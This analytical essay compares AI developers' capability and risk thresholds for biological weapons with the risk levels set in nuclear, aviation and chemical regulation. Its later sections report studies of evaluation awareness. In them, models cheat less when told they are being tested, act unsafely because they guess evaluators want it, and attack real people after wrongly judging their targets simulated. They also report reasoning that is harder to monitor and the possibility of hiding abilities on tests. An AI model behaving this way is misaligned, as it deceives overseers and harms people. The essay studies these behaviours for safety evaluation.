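Anthropic now calls its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its higher one, for new kinds of weapon, CB-2. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic still wrote that it would "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the release, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to make weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 does have CB-1 capabilities and could meaningfully help such a person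 make a known weapon.

In biology, later evidence has tended to support the precaution. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it said it might remove the protections if further tests put Opus 4 below the threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead commits the company to maintaining or improving them for models that can help novices in this way. OpenAI's biology rating has also stayed at High from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6.2.

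Higher thresholds have been harder to judge. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR, an outside group, noted in its review how much that conclusion depended on labor-intensive tests.

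In February 2026, Anthropic had likewise not given Claude Opus 4.6 a precautionary classification for AI research, although the model's ability in that area was hard to judge. It did publish a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, which was close to part of what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. These decisions look more lenient than the one on Opus 4, where similar doubt was enough for Anthropic to apply the full set of safeguards.

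### The burden of proof and the missing evidence

Like the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, precautionary classification places the burden of proof on whoever wants less protection. But a nuclear company has to persuade its regulator, while Anthropic in 2025 had to persuade its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who planned to seek outside opinions but would make the decision themselves. An AI developer can therefore decide for itself how much doubt is acceptable, which may explain why similar doubt led to different results for Opus 4 and Mythos 5.

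The statistical obstacle to testing is far smaller for AI models than for radiation. A direct test of a 70 mSv (7 rem) lifetime dose would need about 200,000 people in each group, whereas OpenAI's novice study had 33 to 48 people in each condition and margins of about 4 to 10 points. A developer could afford a study several times larger. Yet few developers had run any study of this kind by mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one trial at Anthropic, which tested whether a model helps people acquire biological weapons, and none at six other developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta.

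A larger trial would measure the proxy more precisely, but it wouldn't show how well the proxy predicts a real attack. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how scores in its trial translate into real-world help. Some experts think hands-on laboratory skill is a major barrier, while others think this is exaggerated. Having more participants write plans can't resolve that disagreement, just as adding people to a radiation study doesn't correct for differences in smoking. Studies of novices doing harmless laboratory work might help, and Anthropic has funded longer research on practical skills, but the final step from harmless work to a weapon will remain untested.

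Low scores are also weaker evidence that a model is safe than high scores are that it is dangerous. Some models can recognise when they are being tested. Better prompting or further training might also bring out abilities that the testers missed, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower limit on what a model can do.

The biggest difference from LNT is that AI models keep changing. The effect of 10 mSv (1 rem) on a human body is the same now as in 1991, so a good enough study would settle it permanently. A study that cleared Opus 4 would not clear its successor, which might be more capable and arrive within months. Even if Anthropic's classification of Opus 4 was wrong at the time, later models would still have needed the safeguards. LNT can't become correct later in this way, because if radiation has a threshold, the assumption has always been too cautious.

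### Cheap insurance or an arbitrary burden

The case for acting early is that safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 classifiers to need only moderate extra computing power and to interfere with a narrow range of requests, and vetted users could get exemptions. It could also relax the safeguards later, while the harm from a pandemic would be irreversible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear and biological security organization, argued in *Risky Business* that other developers should follow OpenAI's example in classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence.

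Critics can fairly call the classifications arbitrary. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored above the experts' average on the virology questions with images, which was cause for concern by Anthropic's own criterion, yet it stayed under the older safeguards. Opus 4 got the stricter safeguards even though its result in the planning trial was within the acceptable range. Anthropic can reasonably reply that it weighed all the tests together and that the virology questions had become too easy to be informative, but then outsiders can't work out the classification from the published scores. Ho and Berg, of the research institute Epoch AI, questioned how Anthropic had reached its decision and whether such tests measure the danger at all.

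Treating a model as dangerous also burdens people who have ordinary reasons for asking about biology. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's second monitor caught 84% of the content it was meant to block, but OpenAI's own experts had labeled about 35% of what it flagged as harmless. OpenAI accepted these errors to miss fewer dangerous cases.

Anthropic made a much broader trade-off in 2026 with Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The company said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. A less capable model answered them instead. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of affected questions sometimes comically broad. Anthropic defended the decision by saying that better classifiers weren't ready and that waiting for them would have delayed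 the model for everyone by weeks or months.

In August Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed descriptions of harmless uses, and the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. People could now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework. Anthropic had not decided that Fable 5 was any less dangerous, so most of the disruption had come from imprecise safeguards rather than from the decision to treat the model as dangerous. The remaining disruption is harder to remove because the same answer about virology, toxicology or molecular design can help someone develop a medicine or a weapon. Fable 5 still passes questions on these subjects to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

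## Proposals for an acceptable level of AI risk

A developer that classifies its models cautiously still has to decide where to set its capability thresholds. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". The Future of Life Institute found that neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's explained how the company chose its thresholds. A radiation regulator can estimate the risk at a given dose limit and judge whether it is acceptable. Some researchers want AI developers to be able to do the same with their thresholds.

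### Starting from the risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that a company first decide how much risk is too much. For example, it might set a maximum increase in the probability that criminals use its model to cause a given amount of economic damage. The company then builds a risk model, which maps the steps from what an AI model can do to the harm that might follow. It uses this to work out how capable a model would have to be to push the risk over the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests each new model against it.

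The company would still base most of its decisions on capabilities, because tests of capabilities are much more reliable than estimates of risk. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them. For instance, a company might keep a capability threshold that seems to allow too much risk because it has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. If estimates improve, risk thresholds could play a larger part.

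Even in this limited role, a risk threshold has some advantages. Cyberattacks and biological weapons require very different abilities, but a company can measure the harm from both in deaths or dollars and apply the same standard. Setting the limit before testing also makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever the new model can do is acceptable. A risk threshold also makes companies consider how likely harm is. In 2024, according to Koessler and colleagues, developers mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a disaster and paid less attention to how probable that was. This can make thresholds too strict if, for example, the people who would misuse a model are unlikely to get access to it.

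### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, but the steps follow the proposal. Suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 per year to the probability of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose also that 10 people or groups with basic scientific training seriously attempt such an attack each year, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The existing risk is 10 times 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10,000 per year. If the model multiplies each attacker's chance of success by u, then:

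**added risk = attempts × unaided chance × (u − 1)**

Setting the added risk equal to the tolerated level and solving for u gives:

**highest tolerable u = 1 + tolerated added risk / (attempts × unaided chance)**

With these figures u is 2, so the model may at most double an attacker's chance of success.

The developer now has to turn this into something it can test. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a biological attack into stages, from having the idea to releasing the weapon. If there are five stages and an unaided attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each, the chance of completing all five is 0.1⁵, which is the 1 in 100,000 assumed above. A model that raised the chance at one stage from 10% to 20% would double the overall chance. The developer could therefore set its capability threshold at doubling a novice's chance of completing any one stage, and test this on harmless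 laboratory work of similar difficulty. By the usual statistical conventions, a trial would need about 200 people in each group to detect such an improvement.

A model could also double the total by raising the chance at every stage from 10% to about 11.5%. Detecting that improvement at any single stage would take nearly 7,000 people in each group. OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High partly because of a similar concern that small improvements can add up.

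If safeguards prevent 90% of attackers from getting the model's help, the added risk falls to a tenth, and the developer could release a model with a u of up to 11. The same risk threshold therefore leads to two capability thresholds. The developer would need these safeguards for a model with a u above 2, and stronger ones above 11.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. The table changes one of them at a time by a factor of ten, leaving safeguards out:

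| Change to the example | Highest tolerable u |
|---|---|
| No change | 2 |
| Tolerated added risk of 1 in 1,000 per year | 11 |
| Tolerated added risk of 1 in 100,000 per year | 1.1 |
| 1 attempt per year | 11 |
| 100 attempts per year | 1.1 |
| Unaided chance of 1 in a million | 11 |
| Unaided chance of 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 |

The regulator chooses the tolerated risk, but somebody has to estimate the number of attempts and the chance that an unaided attempt succeeds. If both estimates are ten times too low, the true highest tolerable u is 1.01, and almost any model that helps with biology would exceed it. If both are ten times too high, it is 101. The historical record can't narrow this range much. If there were 100 attempts per year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the existing risk would be 1 in 100 per year, and fifty years would still pass without a successful attack about 60%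 of the time.

The example also assumes that the model doesn't affect how many people try. If the model led to 10 more attempts per year, it would use up the whole tolerated risk without improving anyone's chance of success.

It is also unclear what "unaided" means when other companies' models are already available. If a rival's model has already doubled attackers' chances of success, a new model of the same ability seems not to raise them further. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. They don't choose a baseline, but they want whoever sets the threshold to define one clearly.

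### Levels in nuclear power and aviation

Other regulators have chosen very different levels for similar harms. Koessler and colleagues report that Britain's Health and Safety Commission treated a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year as unacceptable for accidents that kill 1,000 people in the transport of dangerous substances. The Swiss environment office set the corresponding level for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in a billion. The worked example uses the British figure. With the Swiss figure, the highest tolerable u would be 1.00001.

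Differences in scope may explain part of the gap, since a limit that covers fewer ways of causing harm should be stricter. American regulators of rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, including explosive debris and toxic gas. They later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. Separate limits for AI-assisted biological attacks, chemical attacks and cyberattacks would add up in the same way.

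The NRC spent years choosing an acceptable level of risk for reactor accidents. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the effort to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, after which a presidential commission asked the agency to explain more clearly how safe it thought reactors should be. An advisory committee proposed trial figures in 1980, and industry groups and companies also made suggestions. Chauncy Starr, of an electricity industry research institute, proposed limiting a person's risk of death to 1 in 10,000 per year, with a design target 10,000 times lower. The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, published a draft for comment in 1982, and began a two-year trial in 1983.

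The final policy, in 1986, set two numerical goals. For an average person living within a mile of a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

The NRC chose the figure of 0.1% because it judged this low enough for people living or working near a plant to have "no special concern" about it, not because of a calculation of costs and benefits. It added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, so 0.1% of that risk is a lifetime chance of about 1 in 5,000. The NRC's public dose limit is much less strict, since under LNT it allows a lifetime risk of about 1 in 290. The two don't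 conflict, because the limit is a legal maximum for any one person, while the 0.1% figure is a goal for the average risk in a population. But they show that even one agency may not have a single acceptable level of risk.

The NRC acknowledged in the policy that it had little direct evidence on the worst accidents. It relied on probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and combine the estimated probability of each failure. A major government study in 1975 provided the first method for assessing the overall risk of American power reactors this way. The NRC decided to compare the mean of the estimates with its goals, and told its staff to examine the uncertainty too. When staff applied the trial version of the goals to past decisions, the results generally agreed with those decisions, though this depended on how staff applied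 the goals and treated the uncertainty. The NRC never intended the goals to be the sole basis for licensing a plant.

Aviation regulators had much better data. In 1988 the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted a standard for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Each should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. European guidance on the equivalent rule derives this number from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed, as a round number, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind, and divided that rate by 100 to set the limit for each. The standard was therefore meant to make new aircraft at least as safe as existing ones.

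No manufacturer can fly a new design for a billion hours to check that the chance of a crash is one in a billion per hour, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts. If a plane crashes only when three independent systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance of a crash in any given hour is one in a billion. This calculation badly underestimates the risk if a single cause can disable all three systems.

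An AI developer today is in a position more like the NRC's than an aircraft manufacturer's, because the disasters it worries about most haven't happened. But the NRC at least had data on how often pumps and valves fail. Attackers are harder to predict than parts because they look for ways around safety systems and may try again after failing. In the 1983 trial version of its goals, the NRC left out sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material because it had no basis for measuring those risks, although it intended to keep them very low. AI-assisted attacks with biological weapons are also deliberate, so the nuclear goals are a weak precedent for putting a number on their risk. The goals are a better precedent for accidents, but AI developers don't have decades of data on standard parts to help them estimate that risk.

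Specialists made some of these points at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held a session with people from AI companies and the nuclear and aviation industries. According to a blog post on the session, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants warned against the comparison with nuclear power and aviation because frontier AI is new, changes constantly and has so many uses. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The dates support this objection. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a limit on the frequency of reactor accidents in 1967, eight years before the American study and 19 years before the NRC's final policy.

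### What companies and governments have adopted

The European Union has gone further than most governments in requiring developers to decide what risk is acceptable. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. Companies can show compliance by voluntarily following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, as they explained in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

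A company that signs the safety chapter must write down and justify its criteria for accepting each major risk. The criteria are normally measurable tiers based on capabilities, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The company must add a safety margin in case its tests missed some abilities, the model improves later or attackers get around the safeguards. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification that includes the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

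The Code of Practice doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may do so in words. The Code's examples include "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". One company could use "unlikely" for 1 in 20 and another for 1 in 10,000, and both could find their models acceptable. The Code does require companies to choose their criteria before releasing a model, which addresses part of the problem that Koessler and colleagues identified.

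Experts broadly support having thresholds but disagree about the details. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 specialists to respond to 98 statements in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and that governments should be able to enforce them. They also agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking and that companies might underestimate risks to stay below a threshold. But there was no consensus on how to justify any particular level. Schuett and colleagues did not directly ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied it.

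A few companies have published numerical limits for their models, but these are not necessarily risk thresholds. In August 2025, xAI aimed for its Grok models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that xAI hadn't connected these limits to any threat scenario or specific safeguards. A model that answers 1 in 25 restricted questions meets the first limit, but this doesn't show whether its answers would help anyone carry out an attack.

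Governments have not agreed on a common level either. The Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, commits its signatories to establishing a shared framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains no numerical limit on risk and lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, and noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

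### Whether the numbers are too precise

A figure such as 1 in 10,000 per year can look more scientific than it is. Participants at the Paris summit session warned that numerical thresholds can hide the value judgements behind them. Companies also have a reason to produce low risk estimates, and uncertainty makes this easy. In the worked example, a company could raise the highest tolerable u from 2 to about 4.3 by assuming 3 attempts instead of 10, and nobody could prove that assumption wrong.

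The usual reply is that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, and Koessler and colleagues argue that developers already decide implicitly how much to accept. Suppose a company sets its capability threshold at a fivefold increase in an attacker's chance of success and never mentions risk. With the figures in the example, it is prepared to add up to 4 in 10,000 per year to the probability of an attack, or up to 4 in 1,000 if there are really 100 attempts per year. The company's actual tolerance is as uncertain as any risk estimate would have been, and outsiders can't dispute it because the company hasn't stated it.

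This reply is convincing about the tolerated level, which can be exact because it is chosen, just as a dose limit of 1 mSv is exact even though the risk from 1 mSv is uncertain. But the reply doesn't improve the risk estimates. A company that announced an added risk of 0.9 in 10,000, just below a limit of 1 in 10,000, would mislead people if the true figure could easily be 50 times higher. It would do better to publish the range and its assumptions about attackers, so that others could repeat the calculation with different figures.

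Koessler and colleagues suggest two ways to use such an estimate without relying on it too much. Exceeding a risk threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests, instead of automatically stopping a release. Different assessors could also estimate the risk at different stages of an attack, which would make it harder for anyone to bias the total towards a convenient answer.

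### Who should set the level

Most people whom a biological attack would kill have no say in a developer's decisions and receive none of its profits. Koessler and colleagues therefore consider regulators the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds, and think companies should do so only until regulators act. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found that in the nuclear, food, medicine and aviation industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to demonstrate that they meet it. Under the EU Code, each AI company does both, but must explain its choice of acceptable risk to the AI Office.

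The specialists in the 2024 survey generally favoured involving several groups in setting thresholds, rather than leaving the decision to governments or companies alone. The NRC's workshops and public comment period are one way to do this, and they gave critics a specific proposal to argue with. But the NRC still made the final decision, and it was choosing a level of risk mainly for people who lived near American power plants and could vote in American elections.

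An AI model released in California could help someone carry out an attack in any country. Koessler and colleagues accept that a risk threshold for AI may therefore have to count harm anywhere in the world. An American regulator would have more authority to set a threshold than an American company does, but it wouldn't answer to most of the people at risk. An international agreement would have a better claim to represent them if it included the countries where the leading developers are based. Under the Paris Call, companies promise to meet safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so countries could still choose different levels of acceptable risk.

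Whoever sets the level will need information from both governments and companies. Intelligence agencies can better estimate how many people might attempt an attack, while developers know more about what their models can do and how people use them. In the worked example, neither could calculate the added risk without the other's information.

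## How cautious assumptions multiply

An assessor usually estimates a risk by multiplying several uncertain quantities, such as how much of a chemical a factory emits, how much of it people breathe in, and how much cancer each unit causes. If the assessor picks a moderately cautious value for each quantity, the result can be extremely cautious.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a risk is the product of three independent factors. Each has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and a 95th percentile of ten times its median. An assessor who sets all three factors at their 95th percentiles estimates the risk at 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, times its median.

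All three factors are unlikely to be that high at once, so the true 95th percentile of the product is much lower than the product of their 95th percentiles. Logarithms make it easier to calculate, because multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, each factor's 95th percentile is 1 unit above its median. The spreads of independent quantities combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the 95th percentile of the product is √(1² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.73, units above the median. This makes it 10^1.73, or about 54, times the median.

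The assessor's figure of 1,000 is more than 18 times higher and lies near the 99.8th percentile. The assessor accepted a 1 in 20 chance of underestimating each factor, but the chance of underestimating the risk is only about 1 in 450. More factors widen the gap:

| Factors, each at its 95th percentile | Resulting estimate, as a multiple of the median | True 95th percentile | Where the estimate lies |
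|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 95th percentile |
| 2 | 100 | 26 | 99th |
| 3 | 1,000 | 54 | 99.8th |
| 5 | 100,000 | 172 | 99.99th |

This depends on the factors being independent and about equally uncertain. If the three factors always rise and fall together, 1,000 is the true 95th percentile. If two of them barely vary, with 95th percentiles only 1.25 times their medians, the cautious estimate is 15.6, which is only about 1.5 times the true 95th percentile of 10.2.

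### How hidden caution distorts priorities

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, accused the EPA and other American agencies of compounding caution in this way. EPA assessors often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. To estimate the highest exposure, they assumed a person who spent a whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. They also used results from the most sensitive animals, and scaled doses from mice to people by surface area instead of weight, which raised the estimated risk about 13-fold. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried only two values for each of three factors and got estimates that differed as much as 35,000-fold.

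Nichols and Zeckhauser's main complaint was that agencies exaggerate some risks more than others. If they exaggerated every risk by the same factor, officials could still rank the risks correctly. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overestimate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B will then look two and a half times as dangerous as A. If an agency bans B and companies switch to A, more people will get cancer. Testing can make this worse, because an agency that always uses results from the most sensitive species will tend to overestimate risk most for substances tested in many species.

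Their main real-world example was the EPA's 1985 decision to cut lead in petrol, which critics feared would increase emissions of benzene, a carcinogen. The EPA had estimated benzene's risk to the whole population from workers who breathed more than 1,000 times as much as the public, assuming that risk falls in proportion to exposure. For lead, it counted only effects that studies had found at or near current exposures, and its estimate for adults covered only white men aged 40 to 59. This uneven caution biased the comparison against removing lead. The EPA still went ahead, because it estimated fewer than four benzene cancers a year from service stations, against possibly 5,000 deaths a year from lead.

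Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted agencies to use the average of the plausible estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be right. If experts see a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the average is about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the cautious estimate. Officials who thought cancer especially bad could give more weight to preventing it, but they would do so openly. Nichols and Zeckhauser acknowledged that some of the probabilities would be subjective.

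### Replies from Finkel and the EPA

Adam Finkel, who argued for cautious defaults in the 1994 dispute, answered the charge of "cascading conservatism" in a footnote to his National Academies essay. When a quantity is uncertain enough, a few very high possible values pull its average up to or above the 95th percentile. Multiplying several such 95th percentiles gives a result below the average risk, and each extra factor makes the result less cautious.

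The mathematics is right, but for a lognormal factor it requires a 95th percentile more than about 220 times the median. In the three-factor example, the average risk is about 19 times the median, so the assessor's figure of 1,000 is still more than 50 times the average. Finkel's reply applies better to the choice between dose-response models, which Nichols and Zeckhauser themselves noted often differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. It doesn't justify combining cautious values for emissions or breathing rates.

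Finkel also pointed out that assessors leave out dangers they don't know about, such as unsuspected routes of exposure, chemicals that make each other more harmful, and people who are unusually susceptible. He accepted that surprises could also be reassuring. But some omissions clearly lower the estimate. When the EPA treats an unstudied chemical as posing no cancer risk, it is in effect multiplying by zero, so the estimated risk is zero however cautious the exposure assumptions are.

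The agency replied in a staff paper, EPA (2004), *An Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices*. It agreed that caution compounds as critics say when all the inputs vary equally, but said they rarely do. The amount of air people breathe differs by perhaps 25% either way, while the concentration of a pollutant may vary a thousandfold. The final estimate therefore depends mostly on which concentration the assessor chooses. At contaminated sites, assessors typically used the average concentration, or a cautious estimate of it, and high values for some of the less variable inputs.

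The paper also warned that an average can be more cautious than a 95th percentile. Of 100 soil samples, 97 might contain 1 part per million of a pollutant and the others 50, 100 and 1,700. The 95th percentile is then 1 part per million, while the average is about 19.5 (the paper misplaces the decimal point and gives 1.947).

Adding risks is different from multiplying factors. The paper cites a 1997 analysis by Cogliano of adding cautious risk estimates for several carcinogens. The total became increasingly improbable as the number of chemicals grew, but it was only two to five times higher than central estimates of the overall risk.

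### How cautious real assessments were

The EPA paper quoted the National Research Council's 1994 finding that there was little evidence the agency's estimates were much higher than the 95th or 99th percentile. In *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997) measured the effect at 141 sites in Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. The EPA's cautious inputs gave risk estimates 27 times as high as average inputs did. With average inputs, cleanup would have been optional at more than 40% of the sites where the EPA had to require it.

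Whether an estimate of 27 times the average risk is too high depends on what the EPA was aiming for. Because a risk can't be negative, the chance that it is at least 27 times its average can't be more than 1 in 27, whatever the shape of the distribution. An estimate that high is therefore above the 96th percentile. If the distribution is lognormal, the estimate is at the 99.5th percentile or higher. By comparison, the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution is never more than about 3.9 times its average. These calculations assume that the inputs are independent and that the ratio of 27 holds at a typical site. The EPA described its high-end values as "around 90% and above", which is broad enough to include such estimates.

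*The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* argued that the EPA's instructions to assessors compounded cautious assumptions and so demanded far more protection than the agency's own standard required. The EPA had decided that no more than 5% to 10% of the people potentially exposed should face a risk above its goal after a cleanup.

The Superfund study compares two ways of calculating a risk rather than counting cancers, so both estimates could be far from the truth if the EPA's dose-response model is wrong. It also describes the programme as it was in the 1990s. *The Superfund Debate*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of later work by Hamilton and Viscusi, noted that many of the issues they raised had since been addressed, though not always as they would have wished. The study is still better evidence than the EPA's general argument that inputs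 rarely vary equally. The EPA itself admitted that without a detailed uncertainty analysis, nobody could tell where in the plausible range its estimates lay.

### The layers in radiation protection

Radiation protection has several layers of caution: the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, the dose estimate, the dose limit, and rules such as ALARA that push doses below the limit. For example, a company estimating the dose to people living near its site may assume that someone stays close to the fence all year.

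Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, the public dose limit allows an added lifetime risk of 0.35%. The stricter figure for emissions to the air lowers this to 0.035%. If the most exposed person actually receives half the estimated dose, and experts give even odds to LNT and to a threshold above these doses, below which radiation does no harm, the average risk is about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000. That is one-fortieth of the risk at the public dose limit.

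Nichols and Zeckhauser's critique applies only to the factor of four, which comes from assumptions inside the estimate, where officials may not notice it. The factor of ten comes from a rule that anyone can read and dispute, so it is risk management. The factor of four is also fairly small compared with the factors that critics found for chemicals. Workers often wear instruments that measure their dose, so the company has less need for cautious assumptions. The ICRP's 5% per sievert is a central estimate of the slope, whereas for chemicals the EPA used the steepest slope that the data could not reject, which by itself usually doubled or tripled the estimate.

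LNT is therefore the main cautious assumption within radiation risk estimates. But layers of caution can still overlap, as when a regulator sets a strict limit because LNT might be right and a company then keeps well below that limit for the same reason.

### Whether AI tests are too cautious

AI developers also add caution at several steps. They try to elicit a model's best possible performance in tests, then add a safety buffer for improvements that might come before the next round. Some thresholds also give early warning, because a model can score too high to pass a rule-out test well before it could give an attacker real help.

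Suppose testers get twice as much help from a model as a typical attacker would, the developer doubles this result as a buffer, and it sets the capability threshold for stricter safeguards at half the level it considers dangerous. The safeguards would then start when the model gave a typical attacker an eighth of the dangerous amount of help. These figures are invented, but the factors multiply as they do in a chemical assessment.

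However, much of this apparent caution only corrects for underestimates. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) remains a key factor in advancing AI capabilities. A developer that tests a model without good scaffolding will therefore miss some of what it can do, and attackers can look for better ways to use it. Similarly, a buffer for future improvements isn't excessive if the improvements arrive. In the example, only the last factor of two might be a true safety margin.

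Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also change how the model behaves. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives some of the results. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

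Testers often check whether a model suspects a test by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, but this may become less reliable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. A model that can solve such problems without written working might also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

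Recognizing that a situation might be a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves, and the evidence is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). If a developer measured 7% when the rate in ordinary use was 34%, doubling the result as a buffer would give 14%, still less than half the true rate. But this was one artificial environment, and peralice called the work very tentative.

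*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found a smaller difference. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning showed it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since some tasks may look more like tests and also be easier to handle safely. In one case, the model decided it was probably in a simulation where refusing might be correct, but did the dangerous thing because it guessed that the evaluators wanted it done.

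OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found an error in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, so the tests overstated how dangerous they were. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions.

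Developers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a standard margin. The error can go either way and differs between models, so they would have to measure it for each one. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticised Anthropic for not doing this with Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had looked for signs of test awareness inside the model, and in 43% of its audit transcripts these signs were linked to a specific choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But according to cheema, the company gave little or no estimate of whether the model would have behaved better or worse without that awareness.

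Testers can also wrongly dismiss bad behaviour because the model's reasoning treated the situation as unreal. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

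These studies examine how models tend to behave, whereas most capability thresholds depend on what a model can do. None of the studies shows a model deliberately failing a biology test. But a low score rules out a dangerous ability only if the model performed as well as it could, and a model would have to recognise the test before it could deliberately hide an ability.

If a model held back whenever it recognised a test, its scores on every test it recognised would be too low, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. The errors would be correlated, whereas the compounding calculation assumes they are independent. In that calculation, three cautious factors overshoot the 95th percentile 18-fold when they are independent, and not at all when they move together. A developer that stacks several cautious assumptions may therefore have a much smaller margin than it appears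 to.

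## What it costs to keep reducing a small risk

Under LNT, even the smallest further cut in dose prevents some cancer. If a million people each receive 0.01 mSv (1 mrem), about a day's natural background radiation, the model predicts about half a cancer death. A company that already meets the dose limit can therefore justify stopping further reductions only by the word "reasonably" in ALARA (as low as reasonably achievable).

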